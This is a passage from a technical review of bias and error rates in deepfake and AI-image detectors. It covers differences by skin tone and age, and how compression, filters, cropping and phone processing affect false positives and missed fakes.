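Lin and colleagues also ran their detectors on the real faces of Casual Conversations v2, and the gender gap in false positives changed in size. For SPSL, another detector that uses the frequency spectrum, the gap fell from 4.4 points on AI-Face to 0.6 on the new faces. UnivFD's grew from 4.5 points to 7.6.

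### Commercial detectors and chatbots

Researchers know much less about the detectors that newsrooms and companies pay for. NewsGuard's test of five commercial tools used only 15 genuine photographs, too few to compare results by race. Trinh and Liu point out that Microsoft trained its Video Authenticator on FaceForensics++, the same video collection they used to train their own detectors. But they did not test Microsoft's tool, and detectors trained on the same videos can make different mistakes.

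The evidence on general AI models is equally thin. When Salamon and colleagues tested six of these models, they hand-picked 50 real photographs to balance age, gender and ethnicity, because roughly 70% of the faces in the source collection are white and only about 4% are Black. They also varied ethnicity in the prompts for the fakes. This keeps one group from dominating the average, but the sample is too small to compare groups. Four ethnic groups of equal size would have about 12 real photographs each, so one false positive would raise a group's false-positive rate by about 8 percentage points.

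### Whether darker skin is always worse off

*Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* concluded that all five contest winners were biased towards lighter skin. As a general rule about detectors, this holds for some errors and some test sets but not for others. The numbers in brackets show how many detectors each result applies to:

| Audit | Source of the labels | Real pictures flagged most often | Fakes missed most often |
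|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and Liu, five detectors | Race and gender, mostly from the collections | Asian women (3), African women (1), Indian women (1) | African men (4), white women (1) |
| *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, five detectors | Skin type, from raters | Probably types V and VI (5) | No figures |
| FakeFinder, one detector | Race, from the lab's staff | East Asian people (1) | Black people (1) |
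| Lin and colleagues, 12 detectors | Skin tone, from software | Light skin (11), dark skin (1) | Dark skin (11), light skin (1) |

The results are most consistent in the last column. In the three audits that measured missed fakes, 16 of 18 detectors missed fakes of Black or dark-skinned people most often. The differences in AI-Face are small, mostly 1 to 3 points, and the FakeFinder figures rest on few videos, but the result recurs under different kinds of labels. It is easy to overlook because public complaints about bias usually concern genuine pictures. For a Black man whose face appears in a fabricated video, the more relevant risk is that the detector passes it as real.

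The audits disagree about whether detectors wrongly flag genuine pictures of darker-skinned people more often. The results for the contest winners, the like-for-like comparisons in Trinh and Liu's data and the FairReL result for Black women all suggest that they do, while AI-Face suggests the opposite. The high rate for Asian women also doesn't fit a simple rule about darkness, because many Asian women have skin as light as that of the white women in the same test.

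The disagreement could come from the labels, the test pictures or the detectors' training. Trinh and Liu sorted faces by race and tested their detectors on collections they had not seen in training. Lin and colleagues sorted faces by pixel colour and tested on held-out pictures from the same sources as the training set. The forgery method can also matter. In the example from Liu, Wang and colleagues, the favoured race changed with the method. They also built FairFD, a racially balanced test collection, and found racial bias in public detectors.

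One more analysis would narrow this down with little extra work. Lin and colleagues have already run all 12 detectors on Casual Conversations v2, which includes skin-tone labels from human raters, but the comparison they published is by gender. Grouping the same results by skin tone would show whether detectors that favour dark faces in AI-Face still do so when skin tone is judged by people instead of calculated from pixel colours.

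## What audits have found by age

In the AI-Face test, 11 of the 12 detectors had a larger error gap between age groups than between skin tones. Lin and colleagues sorted the faces into children (0–14), youths (15–24), adults (25–44), middle-aged people (45–64) and seniors (65 and over), using ages that software had predicted for most of the images. They measured the gap as max equalized odds, which is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. Between age groups, it ranged from 5.4 to 47.5 percentage points, depending on the detector.

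### Real photographs of children

For every detector, the largest age gap was in false positives. The table gives the percentage of real faces in each age band that each detector flagged as fake, followed by the largest gaps by age and by skin tone, in percentage points. ViT-B/16 is a general-purpose image classifier, UCF looks for traces that different forgery methods share, and CORE learns to judge altered copies of an image consistently. DAW-FDD and DAG-FDD, like PG-FDD, are designed to reduce gaps between groups.

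| Detector | Child | Youth | Adult | Middle-aged | Senior | Gap by age | Gap by skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 36.8 | 18.3 | 9.0 | 12.8 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 8.8 |
| EfficientB4 | 16.1 | 22.9 | 19.8 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 6.8 | 8.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 13.3 | 17.2 | 20.9 | 14.9 | 6.3 |
| F3Net | 49.3 | 21.2 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 20.0 | 38.8 | 19.9 |
| SPSL | 37.2 | 20.2 | 9.6 | 13.1 | 19.1 | 27.6 | 8.1 |
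| SRM | 36.8 | 22.4 | 11.9 | 15.3 | 19.6 | 24.8 | 10.0 |
| UCF | 55.9 | 21.1 | 8.4 | 11.7 | 20.4 | 47.5 | 17.3 |
| UnivFD | 19.9 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 22.1 | 17.0 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| CORE | 43.1 | 19.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 | 20.1 | 33.9 | 10.8 |
| DAW-FDD | 56.7 | 23.6 | 11.2 | 15.4 | 26.2 | 45.5 | 14.1 |
| DAG-FDD | 27.0 | 20.0 | 11.7 | 14.6 | 22.4 | 15.2 | 6.6 |
| PG-FDD | 22.8 | 14.3 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 19.7 | 14.8 | 6.5 |

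Ten detectors wrongly flagged real photographs of children more often than those of any other age group, and UCF and DAW-FDD flagged more than half of them. Eleven detectors had their lowest rate on adults, and ten flagged real seniors between 1.6 and 2.5 times as often as real adults. The two exceptions, EfficientB4 and UnivFD, had small gaps between age groups partly because they wrongly flagged so many adults. They also flagged fewer real children than any other detector.

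These gaps are too large to be explained by chance. A detector's overall false positive rate is a weighted average of its rates in the five age bands, and the published figures for all 12 detectors are consistent only if children make up about 3.5% of the real faces. That is roughly 2,800 pictures in the test, enough to estimate a detector's false positive rate for children to within about 2 percentage points if each picture shows a different child.

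The detectors rarely missed fakes of children, and nine of the 12 missed them less often than fakes of any other age group. Eight of those nine, all but EfficientB4, also wrongly flagged real children more often than real people of any other age group, so they leaned towards "fake" when judging a child. A higher threshold for children would reduce the false alarms but would not remove the problem, because 11 detectors also separated real from fake less well for children than for adults, as measured by AUC. UCF's AUC was 0.956 on children and 0.987 on adults.

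Eleven of the 12 detectors were more likely to miss fakes of seniors than fakes of adults, and more likely to flag real images of seniors as fake. Nine detectors missed fakes of seniors more often than those of any other age group. UnivFD missed 5.5% of fakes showing seniors, compared with 2.6% of those showing adults. Moving the threshold for seniors would reduce one error and increase the other.

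The age gap also persisted when Lin and colleagues retrained every detector on random samples of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the training images. Including the versions trained on all the images, the gap by age was larger than the gap by skin tone in 59 of 60 trained detectors. The exception was EfficientB4 trained on all the images. Its age gap of 6.8 points may be partly due to chance, since training on 60% of the images gave it a gap of 28.0 points. UnivFD's age gap stayed between 5.4 and 8.6 points at every training size.

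A fairness method does not necessarily protect children. DAW-FDD evens out a detector's training losses across groups the user specifies, such as races or genders, yet it flagged more real children as fake than any other detector. A method that Ezeakunne and colleagues published in October 2026 did better by age. One of its two best versions beat all 12 detectors on max equalized odds by age, so its gap was below 5.4 points, but neither version beat them all on the demographic parity gap by age.

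### Audits that used other age bands

The 2021 audit of the DeepFake Detection Challenge winners covered only adults, so it could not have found the problem with children. Its oldest age band, 46–85, could also have hidden a weakness on the very old. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* reports that NTechLab, which placed third, performed more consistently across age, gender and lighting than the other four winners.

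Xiong and colleagues used much finer bands for their fake videos of people talking. They estimated ages with FairFace, a program that guesses age, gender and race from a face, and published the detectors' accuracy by band without the number of videos in each. The percentages themselves give a clue to the numbers:

| Estimated age | Accuracy | Smallest count that gives this figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 95.00% | 19 of 20 |
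| 3–9 | 93.88% | 46 of 49 |
| 10–19 | 90.91% | 10 of 11 |
| 20–29 | 87.90% | 109 of 124 |
| 30–39 | 84.48% | 49 of 58 |
| 40–49 | 82.56% | 71 of 86 |
| 50–59 | 85.37% | 35 of 41 |
| 60–69 | 94.12% | 16 of 17 |
| 70 and over | 80.00% | 4 of 5 |

Larger groups could produce the same figures, since 40 of 50 is also 80%. But of the percentages between 80% and 95%, written to two decimals, only about one in 60 could come from a group of 20 or fewer, and four of the nine age bands have such a figure. Several groups were therefore probably very small. If the oldest group had five videos, one more correct answer would have raised its accuracy from 80% to 100%, and the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The drop from 94% for people in their sixties to 80% for those over 70 is therefore not evidence of a real difference in accuracy.

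The decline from 95% for infants to 83% for people in their forties is based on more videos, and it may not contradict AI-Face, even though detectors did worst on children there. The fakes came from FFHQ, a collection of Flickr portraits that includes many children, while the real videos came from FaceForensics++ and a collection of celebrity clips, which probably include few. If most of the children in the test were fakes, accuracy on children mainly measured how many fakes the detectors caught, which the AI-Face detectors also did well. Some of the children's fakes may also have been easier to spot, since Xiong and colleagues noticed that LivePortrait, one of their generators, made more visible errors when the portrait did not show an adult.

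### A dataset with equal numbers at every age

Joshi (2025), in *Age-Diverse Deepfake Dataset*, tried to fix the shortage of children and older people in the videos used to train detectors. She took videos from Celeb-DF and FaceForensics++ and used software to estimate the age of the person in each. Of the 1,575 real videos, none showed anyone under 19 and only five showed someone over 50. All 1,528 fakes showed people aged 19 to 50.

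Joshi then balanced the collection in three steps:

1. She cut back the largest age groups.
2. She filled the gaps among the real examples with photographs from UTKFace, which come with age labels.
3. She made 2,639 new fakes with the face-swap program SimSwap, which put UTKFace faces into videos from the other two collections. Software chose the video whose face best matched the photograph in pose, expression and brightness.

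The new dataset has 525 real examples and about 700 to 760 fakes in each of five age bands, from 0–10 to 51 and over. Joshi trained three detectors on 70% of it and tested them on the rest. Their AUCs were 0.997 or higher overall and above 0.99 in every band. On the same test, the same three designs reached 0.63 to 0.65 after training on Celeb-DF alone and 0.85 to 0.88 after training on FaceForensics++ alone. Joshi concluded that the new dataset makes detection fairer across ages.

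The experiment does not support that conclusion. She did not publish results by age for the detectors trained on the old collections, so there is no earlier gap to compare with. The detectors trained on Celeb-DF did even worse on FaceForensics++ than on the new dataset, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.56, although Celeb-DF and FaceForensics++ cover the same ages. Their poor results on the new dataset are therefore probably due to unfamiliar material rather than unfamiliar ages.

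A detector could also do well on the new dataset by learning to tell image sources apart, without examining faces. Every real example under 19, and 520 of the 525 over 50, is a UTKFace photograph, while the fakes of those ages are frames from swapped videos. The results are consistent with this. The equal error rate, measured at the threshold where false positives and false negatives are equally common, was 0.4% to 0.8% for people over 50 and 1.4% to 3.9% for ages 19 to 35, the only band where all the real and fake examples came from the same video collections.

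Some of the published figures must also be wrong. The reported equal error rate for ages 0 to 10 is 100%, which is impossible with an AUC above 0.999. Joshi says the swaps have good visual quality, citing a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.28 decibels, but good copies usually score above 30.

### Possible causes

Lin and colleagues think detectors wrongly flag children because the training data contain so few of them. By the same weighted-average calculation, adults make up about half of the real faces, followed by middle-aged people, youths, seniors and children, and false positive rates mostly rise in that order. This fits their explanation but doesn't test it, because none of these audits changed only the proportion of children. Adding data in the same proportions had mixed effects. When the training set grew from 20% of the images to all of them, it contained five times as many children, but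 the age gap narrowed by more than 10 points for only four detectors. It stayed within about 4 points of its earlier size for six and widened by 9 or more for two.

Another proposed cause is that image generators mostly produce young adults. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked eight generators for 1,000 portraits each of "a person", with no age specified. For six of the generators, more than 80% of the faces were of people aged 20 to 39. The share of faces that looked 40 or older ranged from 0% to 21.5% across the generators, compared with about 37% of the world's population. Auditors therefore need to specify age in their prompts to get enough fakes of older people.

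The skew is well established, but its effect on detectors is conjecture. A detector trained on few fakes of older people might miss them later, which would fit the AI-Face results for seniors but would not explain why detectors flag real children as fake. AI-Face also draws its fakes from older generators. The published rates imply that fakes make up nearly the same share of its pictures of children (73%) as of adults (74%), so the detectors could not simply have learned that children's faces are more often fake.

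Skin texture is a third possible explanation, also conjectural. Lin and colleagues averaged the frequency spectra of images from each source and found that generators often produce overly smooth pictures. Children have smooth skin, so a detector that treats smoothness as a sign of synthesis would flag them. But most detectors flagged seniors, who have wrinkled skin, about twice as often as adults, so smoothness cannot be the whole explanation.

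Wrinkles might mislead a detector in another way. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) studied software that recognises facial expressions and found that it often mistook older people's neutral faces for sad or angry ones, and their sadness for disgust. The suggested reason for mistaking sadness for disgust is that wrinkles and folds resemble features the software had learned to associate with disgust in younger people. This is also a hypothesis, and it concerns a different task. Researchers could test deepfake detectors directly by softening the skin in real photographs of adults and checking whether the false positive rate rises towards the rate for children.

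The gap may also come partly from the sources of the photographs. About 60% of AI-Face's real faces come from IMDb and Wikipedia profiles, which mostly show adults, so its real photographs of children may come disproportionately from FFHQ. Developers have trained many face generators on FFHQ, so a detector might flag a real FFHQ photograph because it has the same framing and finish as those generators' fakes. Comparing children with adults within FFHQ alone would show whether this accounts for part of the gap.

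*FairSSD* (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024) also found errors at both ends of the age range in audio. Most of the six synthetic-speech detectors it tested wrongly flagged genuine recordings of teenagers and people in their sixties more often than those of other ages. Skin texture cannot explain these errors, so the detectors must have some other weakness.

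## How the photograph itself changes the error rate

A detector can classify the same genuine portrait differently when it receives the camera's original file than when it receives a copy that someone has smoothed, cropped and sent through a messaging app. Some processing raises the detector's score for how likely a picture is to be fake, so real pictures look fake, while other processing lowers it, so fakes pass as real. Processing can also bring the scores of real and fake pictures closer together, which makes both errors more common. If two groups' pictures go through different cameras, apps or filters, these effects can give the groups different error rates.

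### What processing does to the traces

Many detectors rely on fine detail, the small differences between neighbouring pixels that make up an image's high frequencies. Everyday processing changes this detail in several ways:

- JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the amounts. It rounds the fine patterns most, so traces that a generator left there shrink or vanish.
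- Resizing calculates new pixels from the old ones. Enlarging a real photograph this way leaves regular relationships between neighbouring pixels, much like a generator's up-sampling.
- Blur removes natural texture from real photographs as well as a generator's traces from fakes.
- Low light gives the camera's sensor little to record, so random noise makes up more of the picture. Many phones then merge several frames and remove the noise, which can leave a real photograph unusually smooth.
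- Cropping keeps the remaining pixels but may cut off the altered part of a picture or too much of an invisible watermark.

Messaging apps typically shrink a photograph and compress it again, so the recipient gets a copy with both kinds of loss.

Compression was the image property most clearly linked to errors in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a test of five detectors combined into one. The combined detector misjudged 106 of 2,000 images, 66 of them real and 40 fake. The misjudged images had a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel, compared with 0.36 for the others. Contrast and sharpness made no measurable difference, and brightness made only a marginal one. However, the comparison pools errors on real and fake images, and some of the link may come from what the pictures showed, since a picture of a plain wall takes up few bytes even when lightly compressed.

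### The format trap

In GenImage, a collection that many developers use for training, the real images are JPEG files and the generated ones are uncompressed. A detector can therefore do well on it by recognising JPEG compression. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) found that compressing the generated images made detectors much more likely to call them real. Compression might simply have destroyed the generators' traces, so the paper also tested real portraits, which have no such traces. The more the portraits were compressed, the more often the detectors correctly called them real, so the detectors were treating compression itself as evidence of authenticity. A fake that has been through several apps would be more likely to pass as real, while a genuine photograph exported without compression would be at greater risk of being called fake.

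Image format still affects later detectors. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, took 7,200 images, half real and half generated, and made four versions of each: unprocessed, JPEG, WebP (another compressed format) and a simulation of three reposts on social media. They tested detectors on all 16 pairings of a version for the real images with a version for the fakes, then measured how much the AUC (where 100 is perfect) changed when the real and fake images swapped versions. A detector that ignored format would show no change. For eight of the ten trained detectors, the average change was between 5.7 and 35.7 points.

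NPR, which looks at relationships between neighbouring pixels, changed the most. In its worst pairing the AUC was 13.2, so a randomly chosen real image scored higher than a randomly chosen fake 87% of the time. SimplicityPrevails and CuRe changed by only 3.0 and 0.6 points. The direction of the change varied between detectors, so an auditor cannot assume that compression always makes pictures look real.

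Xu and colleagues also saved 80 genuine photographs in 133 combinations of size and compression, and scored them with a simple detector built from two text descriptions. Changing the combination typically moved a photograph's score by 0.91 standard deviations. If the scores of real photographs follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 1% of them, an upward shift of that size would raise the false positive rate to about 8%.

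Differences in how images were saved can also distort tests of robustness. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a detector whose AUC on GenImage rose after heavy compression. The rise halved when the testers first saved every image as a JPEG of the same quality. Nearly all of the remaining rise came from the low-resolution images of one old generator.

Image size, like format, can reveal whether an image is real or generated. Pandey (2026) found in *Déjà VAE* that every real image in Chameleon, a benchmark of pictures collected from the web, is 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 generated images is. A program that checked only the width would make one mistake in about 26,000 images.

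When real and generated images differ in size, the method used to match them can change which detector catches more fakes. Pandey matched real photographs to the sizes of the corresponding generated images in two ways, by shrinking them and by cropping them. His detector caught 4.4 percentage points more fakes than a competitor when he shrank the photographs and 9.7 points fewer when he cropped them. An auditor should therefore test both versions before ranking detectors.

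### Blur, beauty filters and retouching

Blur can cause opposite kinds of error. Many image generators build a compressed representation of a picture, then use a decoder network to turn it into pixels. Compressing such a picture and decoding it again with the same network changes it very little, whereas an ordinary photograph changes more. The detector AEROBLADE flags pictures that change little. A blurred photograph also changes little because it has less fine detail to lose, so AEROBLADE can mistake it for a generated picture.

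Pandey set AEROBLADE's threshold to flag about 5% of real images, then slightly blurred other real images and saved them again. AEROBLADE flagged 48% of the blurred images from GenImage, and 23% and 25% of those from two other collections. SimLBR, which uses a picture's overall content, flagged only 4% to 8%. Pandey's own detectors kept false alarms on blurred photographs at 5% or less, but a mild blur, or one resize followed by JPEG compression, reduced the share of fakes they caught by 19 to 27 percentage points.

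Beauty filters make a similar change, but only to the face. Concas, La Cava and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Beauty*, trained two networks, AlexNet and VGG19, on the celebrity face swaps of Celeb-DF and then smoothed the skin in the test images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, applied four kinds of retouching and measured the errors of a third network, ResNet50. Yang, Wang and colleagues treat real images as the positive class, so the table converts their figures. It gives each error rate before filtering and after the strongest version of each filter.

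| Filter | Detector | Real images flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin smoothing (Concas and colleagues) | AlexNet | 22.4% → 57.0% | 22.3% → 8.0% |
| Skin smoothing (Concas and colleagues) | VGG19 | 30.2% → 25.0% | 30.1% → 48.4% |
| Skin smoothing (Yang and colleagues) | ResNet50 | 27.1% → 39.3% | 21.7% → 20.5% |
| Face brightening | ResNet50 | 27.1% → 28.6% | 21.7% → 35.0% |
| Face lifting | ResNet50 | 27.1% → 31.6% | 21.7% → 26.9% |
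| Eye enlargement | ResNet50 | 27.1% → 33.6% | 21.7% → 19.5% |

Smoothing made AlexNet flag more than half of the real faces as fake, but it made VGG19 miss nearly half of the fakes. Both networks were trained on the same videos, so an auditor cannot predict the direction of the error from the filter alone. The filter's strength also matters. Slight smoothing raised the share of fakes that ResNet50 missed from 21.7% to 33.3%. With heavy smoothing, that share was 20.5%, but false positives rose. All three detectors performed poorly even without a filter, so the size of these changes may not carry over to better detectors.

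The effect was larger for morphs, pictures that blend two people's faces so that both can use the same identity document. Even the lightest smoothing raised VGG19's false positive rate from 18.1% to 90%, and stronger smoothing raised it to 100%. The rates after filtering are all multiples of ten, which suggests that the test had few genuine faces. The result should still concern firms that check selfies, since some phones smooth skin by default.

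### Edits and crops

AI-assisted editing leaves most of a photograph untouched, so a detector has less to find. Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026), in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, used AI to alter parts of real photographs and asked three general AI models to judge 25 of the results. The models were more often right when the edit covered more of the picture (rank correlation 0.55). Small edits can still matter a great deal. In a Chinese case, someone used editing software to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone.

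Harmless edits can make detectors flag real photographs as fake. This happened with lightly edited news photographs in NewsGuard's test and perhaps with the politicians' pictures that Full Fact investigated.

Cropping can make a detector that reads watermarks miss AI-generated images. In July 2026 Meta previewed a tool that looks for the invisible watermark in pictures made by its own generator, Muse Image. Reuters tested the tool on 40 of these pictures (Vyas and Davis, 2026, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*). It verified all 40 originals but failed to verify 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. With only 40 pictures, the true failure rate for such crops could plausibly be about 40% to 70%. Meta had said on its website that the tool could identify cropped images. The company told Reuters that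 the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping might remove the signal. Cropping does not add a watermark, so it does not make the tool mistake real photographs for fakes.

### Phone cameras and poor light

Phones now alter photographs before the user sees them. According to *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026), some recent phones use generative AI for digital zoom and night shots, and it can invent detail that the lens never captured. Most of the added detail is harmless, such as sharper edges or textures. But a detector that looks for traces of neural networks could find them in a photograph that the user never edited.

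In a small experiment, *Deepfakes* (2025) compared photographs of identical scenes that an iPhone 13 mini took in good and poor light. The phone automatically merges and enhances frames in poor light, and the accuracy of a detector that uses frequency patterns dropped by 50% on those photographs. Since the photographs were genuine, the additional errors were presumably false positives. The experiment covered one phone model, and *Deepfakes* calls it a proof of concept.

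*LAION-Mobile*, a much larger test with about a million smartphone photographs, found that scene brightness did not explain false positives. At a threshold of 0.5, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 98.1%, depending on the detector. *LAION-Mobile* attributes the errors to the processing that the photographs went through and to the images used to train each detector. The two results can both be right if a dark scene causes errors only when it triggers heavy processing. Most of the LAION-Mobile photographs predate generative processing on phones, so they cannot show how detectors treat photographs from the newest phones. That would take controlled photographs from those phones.

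The direction of the light may also matter. Yang and colleagues tested three detectors on faces lit from different directions, and the accuracy of one, NPR, ranged from 56.7% to 91.0%. Strong light from above or below generally made detection harder, and light from one side sometimes made it easier. They report accuracy and a related combined score, so the results do not separate false positives from missed fakes.

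Surveillance footage combines poor light, low resolution and heavy compression. Kamali and colleagues compared 25 AI-generated "CCTV" images with real CCTV frames. Although they asked the generator for grainy, low-resolution footage, its images were about three times as sharp as the real frames by a standard measure (a median of 649, compared with 212). A detector tested on such fakes could succeed by treating sharp footage as fake, and then mistake real footage from a good modern security camera for fake. Kamali and colleagues did not measure how often detectors wrongly flag real footage.

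### Pictures that have already circulated

Pictures shared online have often been through several of these changes. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 24 detectors and general AI models on 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated with news events and online claims, and on 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. When a fake came from a post with text or interface elements around it, they tested both the whole post and a crop of the picture. The last two columns cover the 126 fakes for which the two versions differed.

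| Detector or model | Real photographs flagged | Fakes caught, all 600 (cropped) | Fakes caught, whole post | Same fakes, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 1.7% | 22.8% | 10.3% | 14.3% |
| B-Free | 3.1% | 36.3% | 25.4% | 27.8% |
| AIDE | 12.4% | 21.3% | 11.9% | 34.9% |
| CO-SPY | 26.5% | 33.5% | 27.8% | 37.3% |
| FakeVLM | 49.5% | 66.5% | 55.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.4% | 54.5% | 54.8% | 50.0% |
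| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 1.6% | 60.0% | 77.8% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.7% | 40.5% | 61.9% | 34.1% |

The first four rows are detectors that examine only the image. None of the ten detectors of this kind caught more than 38% of the fakes, and their detection rates for fakes were 21 to 70 percentage points below their averages on eight other benchmarks. Five of them did better on real photographs than they had on those benchmarks. With circulated pictures, then, these detectors mainly erred by missing fakes rather than by flagging real photographs. The test does not separate the loss caused by compression from the loss caused by unfamiliar generators or small edits.

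Cropping out the rest of the post usually helped the image-only detectors, probably because the fake then filled more of the picture. It hurt most of the general models, since a caption or visible mark can help them recognise a fake they would otherwise accept. Cropping a screenshot before checking it may therefore improve one tool's answer and worsen another's.

The false positive rates may understate how often detectors mislabel ordinary users' pictures. To be sure of provenance, Yu and colleagues chose photographs with a photographer's credit or an editorial or archive record, which a blurred family snapshot from a group chat lacks. The 638 photographs also came from only 89 web pages, so they are less varied than one might expect from a sample of that size.

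Detectors also perform worse on social media material in other collections. In *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and Karageorgiou (2025) found that detectors that did very well on curated benchmarks struggled with images from major platforms. The team raised AUC by an average of 26.87% by adjusting the detectors' design, including how they process images, so part of the decline is avoidable. Yang and colleagues tested detectors on clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms, and one detector's accuracy fell from 99% on its usual benchmark to 69% on these clips.

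Yang and colleagues also added common overlays to test footage. Four detectors that had been at least 98.9% accurate fell to about 66% when the footage carried a watermark (a visible logo or text). Detectors with different designs rarely lose the same amount of accuracy, so all four may have started giving nearly every clip the same verdict. If so, 66% would just be the share of clips for which that verdict was right.

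### Whose pictures arrive damaged

Damaging a picture can lower a detector's accuracy without widening its error gap between groups. Lin and colleagues altered the AI-Face test images by random cropping, rotation, brightness and contrast changes, colour changes, blur and JPEG compression, and compared each detector's AUC and its error gap across six groups defined by gender and skin tone before and after. The AUC clearly fell, but the gap sometimes narrowed, as it did for four of the 12 detectors after rotation. The three detectors designed for fairness had trouble keeping their gaps small.

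This experiment damaged every group's pictures equally, but in practice some groups' pictures may already be more damaged than others'. Suppose a detector flags 5% of lightly compressed real photographs and 15% of heavily compressed ones, regardless of who is in them. If 20% of group A's pictures and 60% of group B's are heavily compressed, the detector flags 7% of group A's real pictures and 11% of group B's. Applying the same compression to both groups' pictures would not reveal this gap.

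People with low incomes tend to keep phones longer and buy cheaper ones, and people with slow or expensive connections have more reason to send small files. Their pictures may therefore reach a detector with more noise and compression, but this does not necessarily mean more false positives. Detectors that associate JPEG compression with real photographs would flag these pictures less often and miss more of the fakes that circulate alongside them. Older phones also do less AI processing, so detectors that flag the output of the newest cameras might not flag their photographs.

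The Myanmar confession video and the photographs of mass graves in Iran cannot show how often detectors fail on pictures from outside North America and Europe. Journalists reported these cases because the verdicts were wrong or disputed, and nobody counted how many pictures from the same countries those tools judged correctly.

Casual Conversations v2 could supply part of the missing count. Its participants recorded real videos in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the United States and Vietnam. Lin and colleagues report that all 12 detectors were less accurate on these faces than on AI-Face, but the AI-Face figure includes fakes, which the detectors seldom missed. When only real faces are compared, five of the 12 detectors had lower false positive rates on Casual Conversations v2 than on AI-Face. UCF's rate was 13.6% on AI-Face and 7.0% on Casual Conversations v2, while UnivFD's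 rose from 18.6% to 32.0%. Breaking down these rates by country, and by the resolution and compression of each recording, would show whether detectors flag people in some countries more often and whether video quality explains the difference.

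## Separating the effect of skin tone from the effect of the photograph

A group whose pictures are more often dim or heavily compressed can have a higher false positive rate even if the detector's score does not depend on skin tone. The detector might also do worse on dark skin in any light, or dim light might degrade pictures of dark skin more than pictures of light skin. All three can produce the same overall gap, but they need different fixes.

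### One gap, two explanations

Suppose that a detector flags 4% of real bright pictures and 12% of real dim ones, whoever is in them. Of group A's pictures, 20% are dim, and of group B's, 50% are. The overall false positive rates are then

A: 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 12% = 5.6%

B: 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 12% = 8%.

The gap of 2.4 percentage points comes entirely from the different mix of bright and dim pictures in each group. An auditor can find this by stratifying, or sorting the pictures by light level and comparing the groups within each level. Here both groups have error rates of 4% in bright pictures and 12% in dim ones.

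Reweighting reduces the same comparison to one number. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 real pictures of group B, 500 bright (20 flagged) and 500 dim (60 flagged). To match group A's mix, each bright picture counts as 1.6 pictures and each dim one as 0.4. The weighted count of flagged pictures is 20 × 1.6 + 60 × 0.4 = 56, or 5.6%, which is group A's rate.

Now suppose that dim light hurts group B more, so that the detector flags 20% of its dim pictures.

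| | Bright pictures flagged | Dim pictures flagged | Share of pictures that are dim | Overall false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4% | 12% | 20% | 5.6% |
| Group B, same effect of dim light | 4% | 12% | 50% | 8% |
| Group B, stronger effect of dim light | 4% | 20% | 50% | 12% |

The gap is now 6.4 points, and the adjusted gap depends on which group's mix of bright and dim pictures the auditor uses. With group A's mix, group B's rate would be 7.2%, leaving a gap of 1.6 points. With group B's mix, group A's rate would be 8%, leaving a gap of 4 points. Both calculations are correct. Group B's larger share of dim pictures alone accounts for 2.4 points, the greater rise in its rate in dim light alone accounts for 1.6, and the remaining 2.4 arise only because the two occur together. An auditor who publishes a single adjusted gap could pick whichever figure looks better, so readers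 also need the rates at each light level.

Stratifying takes a lot of pictures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 12% and 20%, an auditor needs about 330 real dim pictures from each group. Since only a fifth of group A's pictures are dim, the auditor would have to collect about 1,650 real pictures from that group. With several conditions, some strata will be almost empty, so auditors usually fit a regression model instead. The model needs a term for the group, one for each condition and one for each combination of group and condition. Leaving out the combination terms amounts to assuming that dim light affects both groups equally.

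### What an adjusted gap leaves out

In the first version of the example, the adjusted gap is zero. A platform that received 100,000 real uploads from each group would still wrongly flag 8,000 from group B and 5,600 from group A. The adjustment shows the developer that the detector needs to improve on dim pictures, but it doesn't help the 2,400 additional people flagged in group B, who may own cheaper phones or work at night. An auditor should use the unadjusted gap to judge harm and the adjusted gap to look for its cause.

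Adjustment can also remove part of the effect the auditor wants to measure. If the auditor groups pictures by face brightness, many dark-skinned people will fall into the dim group because of their skin. Comparisons within that group will then be between dark-skinned people in good light and light-skinned people in poor light, which hides any effect of skin tone that works through brightness. The auditor can avoid this problem by measuring the light with a meter or from the brightness of a standard background. The exposure settings stored in the file are a weaker substitute, because many phones adjust them to the face.

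### Exposure, contrast and noise

Dark skin reflects less light, so a camera has less light to record. On the 0-to-100 lightness scale, most people's skin falls between about 23 and 66, according to Biometric Update's *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy*. By the standard conversion, skin at the dark end of that range reflects about 4% of the light that falls on it and skin at the light end about 35%, roughly nine times as much.

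Darker skin reflects less light, so under the same lighting and exposure its image is noisier relative to its brightness. The number of photons a pixel collects varies randomly by about its square root. If a pixel collects 900 photons from light skin, the variation is about 30, or 3%. If it collects 100 from skin that reflects a ninth as much, the variation is about 10, or 10%. Brightening the picture afterwards amplifies the noise along with the face.

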